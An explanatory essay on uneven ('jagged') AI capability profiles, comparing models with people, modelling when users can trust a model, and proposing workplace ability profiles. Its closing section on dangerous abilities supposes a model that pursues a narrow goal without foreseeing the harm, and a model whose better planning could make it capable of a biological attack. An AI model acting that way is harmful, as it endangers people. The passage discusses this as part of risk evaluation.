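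These percentages are only illustrative, because the human mathematics scores came from competitors who had qualified for a difficult contest, while the puzzle scores came from a more ordinary sample. If Morris and colleagues had compared the models with average adults at mathematics too, both models would probably have reached the limit of 3, which would have made their indexes 2.01 and 1.27.

The choice of tasks matters just as much, since two vocabulary tests might have made both models look even. Morris and colleagues picked their two tasks to illustrate the method and do not endorse them as the right tests.

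The limit of 3 can also make a model look less uneven as it improves. A model with z-scores of 5 and 2 has an index of 0.5, because the 5 counts as 3. If it improves to 9 and 3, its index falls to 0, although the gap between the two scores has doubled.

### The case for a difference in degree

Ordinary people's abilities are also uneven. If the tests in a long battery correlate at 0.4, the earlier arithmetic implies that a typical person's scores have a standard deviation of 0.77 around that person's mean. This standard deviation is the same quantity as J, so a model with a J of 0.9 on such a battery would be only slightly more uneven than a typical person.

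The index also hides this human unevenness, because it uses an average over many people as its standard. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness is an "inherently anthropocentric concept", and the comparison can easily be reversed. Measured against the four invented models in the previous section, an average person would score 3.1 standard deviations below the models' mean at mathematics and 3.1 above it at visual puzzles, and so would look jagged by the models' standards.

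Brain-injured patients and savants extend the range of human profiles much further. D.F. could post a card through a slot whose angle she could not report, and L.E. could name the weekdays of remote dates despite severe deficits in every area of thinking researchers tested. If a human mind can have such a profile, an equally surprising one in a machine does not by itself prove that the machine is a different kind of thing.

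Which abilities are missing arguably matters more than how uneven the abilities are. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that employers test job candidates for specialist skills because they assume that all adults share certain basic abilities, such as perceiving their surroundings, reasoning and communicating. Employers can't assume this about an AI system. An accountant and a model might have the same jaggedness index, but the accountant might be weak at drawing and French, while the model might be weak at reading charts.

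Patients such as D.F. also lack abilities that employers assume people have, but such patients are rare, and those around them usually know about the injury. The reply therefore gives employers a good reason to treat models differently from human candidates, even if it doesn't show a deep difference between minds.

### The case for a difference in kind

People often can't predict which tasks a model will fail. The consultants did not know that the business problem was beyond GPT-4, though they were experts in that kind of work. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT 3.5's errors in school mathematics were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. If difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for a model, seeing the model solve a hard problem is little evidence that it can solve easier ones.

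Defenders of the view that the difference is one of degree can reply that failures that are hard to predict may still follow a pattern. Mineault and colleagues mention recent progress in training AI systems to predict when other AI systems will succeed, which would be impossible if failures followed no pattern. People's failures can be surprising too. Few people would guess that most of Griggs and Cox's students solved the card problem about drinkers, when most people fail the one about letters.

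Mineault and colleagues think that models fail in a different way from people, as well as on different tasks. In their chess example, models wrote the code for a working board but set up impossible positions. They argue that a novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces move, but would at least have checked that the page could be used to practise endgames. Melanie Mitchell takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), describing AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by nonhuman mechanisms.

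Mineault and colleagues also compared how quickly people's and models' chances of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a worker has the same chance in every minute of making a mistake that makes them fail the task. If they complete half of all one-hour tasks, they will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, an eighth of three-hour tasks and about 80% of 19-minute tasks.

The ratio of the task length completed 80% of the time to the length completed half the time was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If success rates follow a standard curve called a Weibull distribution, then on tasks ten times as long as those they complete half the time, recent models would succeed about 3% of the time and people about 21%.

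Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better on long tasks because they notice and correct their mistakes. They found that the ratio for models hardly changed while the length of task that models could complete with 50% success grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. This suggests that models now make mistakes much less often but have not become much better at recovering from them.

But the comparison may exaggerate the difference if the human figure combines people of different ability. Suppose half of a group are experts who nearly always succeed and half are novices who soon fail. The group's success rate will fall quickly at first and then level off, even if nobody ever corrects a mistake.

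The chess example is also less convincing than it was. Mineault and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and expected that later ones might not make the same mistake. The faults Mollick found a year later were more like a student's. But with both Fable's joyless website and the impossible chess positions, the model failed to check whether its work served its purpose.

Another argument for a difference in kind is that models acquire their abilities differently from people. Mineault and colleagues think that models improve most where training data and benchmarks are plentiful. People write down their conclusions far more often than they describe noticing that something was wrong, so training text contains few examples of that noticing. Shu and Wei (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, but they did no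 experiments.

People's abilities also depend on what they practise and what others reward, as DG's did when he moved from calendars to highway maps. A different history need not produce a different kind of mind. A clearer difference is that a child who practises nothing but chess still learns to walk, talk and recognise faces, whereas a model may have no comparable abilities that develop regardless of its training.

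The difference in unevenness between models and people therefore looks like one of degree, and it was shrinking on the two tests that Morris and colleagues used. A better case for a difference in kind is that observers can't take the same abilities for granted in models as in people, but this case rests on a few examples and one disputable comparison of success rates. Morris and colleagues also allow that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes Mollick wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last.

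### When users cannot tell where a model will fail

Whichever side is right, users still have to decide when to trust a model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares this to crossing a bridge whose pylons are the questions an AI can answer correctly. The planks sag between pylons, and longer spans are more dangerous.

Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Someone who considers 6 metres the safe limit and can't see the pylons should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average seems safe. If they could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

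In the full model, the questions that the AI can answer are scattered at random along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. The AI has to estimate the answers in between. If a question is at a distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, then:

expected squared error = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Averaged over all questions, it is 1/(3λ), twice what it would be if the same number of points were evenly spaced.

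Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, not using the AI is worth 0, and an answer's value falls as its error rises. Let R be the error at which an answer is worth 0, divided by the AI's average error. R is low when mistakes do more harm. The table gives the average value per question for three values of R. The middle two columns of values follow from Gans's formulas. The last column applies the same reasoning to evenly spaced points, for a user who trusts every answer.

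| R | Uneven AI, user can't tell where it is reliable | Uneven AI, user can tell | Even AI, user can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

When R is 0.5, a user who has to trust the uneven AI on every question would be better off without it. A user who knows where it is reliable still benefits, because they can use it only in those areas. The even AI gives no net benefit on average to a user who trusts every answer, because the harm from its errors in the middle of each gap cancels out the benefit of its accurate answers near the known points. When mistakes are this harmful, telling the user where the uneven AI is weak would help more than making it even, but the reverse is true when R is 1 or 2.

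Gans also uses the bridge to explain why better AI models can still surprise people. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance people cross. Errors become smaller everywhere, yet the AI's weak areas are just as weak compared with its strong ones. This conclusion depends on new knowledge being spread in the same way as the old. Developers who look for an AI's failures and train it on them would fill the longest gaps first. Gans's model is also theoretical, so it can't show how random the gaps in a real AI system are.

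### Testing the abilities a job requires

Prunty and colleagues agree that predictability should be the main concern, and argue that a less capable system may be more useful if people can tell when it will fail. They compare an average benchmark score to the statement that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts. People can't use that figure to predict how she will do at 3 metres without knowing how high the bars were. If they know that she reliably clears anything up to 2 metres and nothing higher, they can predict that she will fail.

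To measure AI abilities, researchers had two language models rate more than 19,000 benchmark questions for how much memory, social understanding and other abilities each required. They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems from the questions each got right. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work said which abilities mattered most for their main activities. The AI systems' scores varied more across abilities than across model families, so an employer may learn more by asking which abilities a job needs than which company makes the best model.

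The way an employer combines the scores also matters. Suppose a job depends equally on two abilities, and one system scores 9 and 1 on them while another scores 4 and 4. The first has the higher ordinary average, 5 against 4. But Prunty and colleagues use a geometric mean, which penalises weak points and gives the first system √(9 × 1), or 3, and the second 4. If the job is impossible without both abilities, even 3 is too high, and the employer should look only at the lower score.

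Prunty and colleagues stress that the method finds promising candidates for a trial but doesn't test whether a system reaches the level a job needs. It also omits two abilities that many jobs require. The researchers dropped attention and self-control, as well as remembering to do something later, because the two language models disagreed so much about which questions demanded them.

Another Google DeepMind group proposes a broader profile. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten abilities that they call cognitive faculties:

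- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and changing approach
- problem solving
- social cognition

Burnell and colleagues would test each faculty with several kinds of task that developers had never seen. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, which would avoid the mismatched samples in the jaggedness example. A model's profile would show the percentage of people the model outperformed on each faculty. They say that good tests do not yet exist for several of the ten faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition.

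They suggest that a system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle with some real work. But most people would also fall below the median on at least one faculty. If people's scores on the ten faculties correlate with each other at 0.5 and follow a normal curve, only one person in 11 will be above the median on all of them. A system above the median on all ten would therefore be more consistent than most people, and falling short on some might still leave it fit for many jobs.

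An employer therefore needs to know what level of each ability a job requires, which may be far above the median for reasoning and far below it for social cognition. Correlations between models' scores can help predict which of two systems is better at the job, but not whether either is good enough. In the chess example, the model coded a working board but produced invalid positions, so its result on one task didn't show whether it could do the other.

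Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including any tools it will have, on the actual work. A profile can help explain why a system failed, but it leaves out some things that matter, such as the system's tendency to take risks.

### Dangerous abilities

The same approach applies to judging whether a model is dangerous. AI companies' safety policies mostly focus on high ability in particular areas, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Morris and colleagues think evaluators should also track a model's weakest abilities, because a complicated attack requires several skills together. A model with extensive knowledge of biology but poor planning ability might be unable to carry out a biological attack alone. If its planning improved, the danger could rise sharply even if its knowledge of biology stayed the same.

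That weakness offers less protection against misuse, because a person who plans well could use the model only for the biology. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do by itself should therefore pay close attention to its weakest relevant ability. If they are worried about human attackers, they should ask which skills the model could provide that those attackers lack.

Some weaknesses make a model more dangerous. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that is excellent at coding but poor at understanding its situation, which might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the harm. They note that researchers have not yet established how jaggedness relates to real risks, so neither a low nor a high jaggedness index is evidence that a model is safe.
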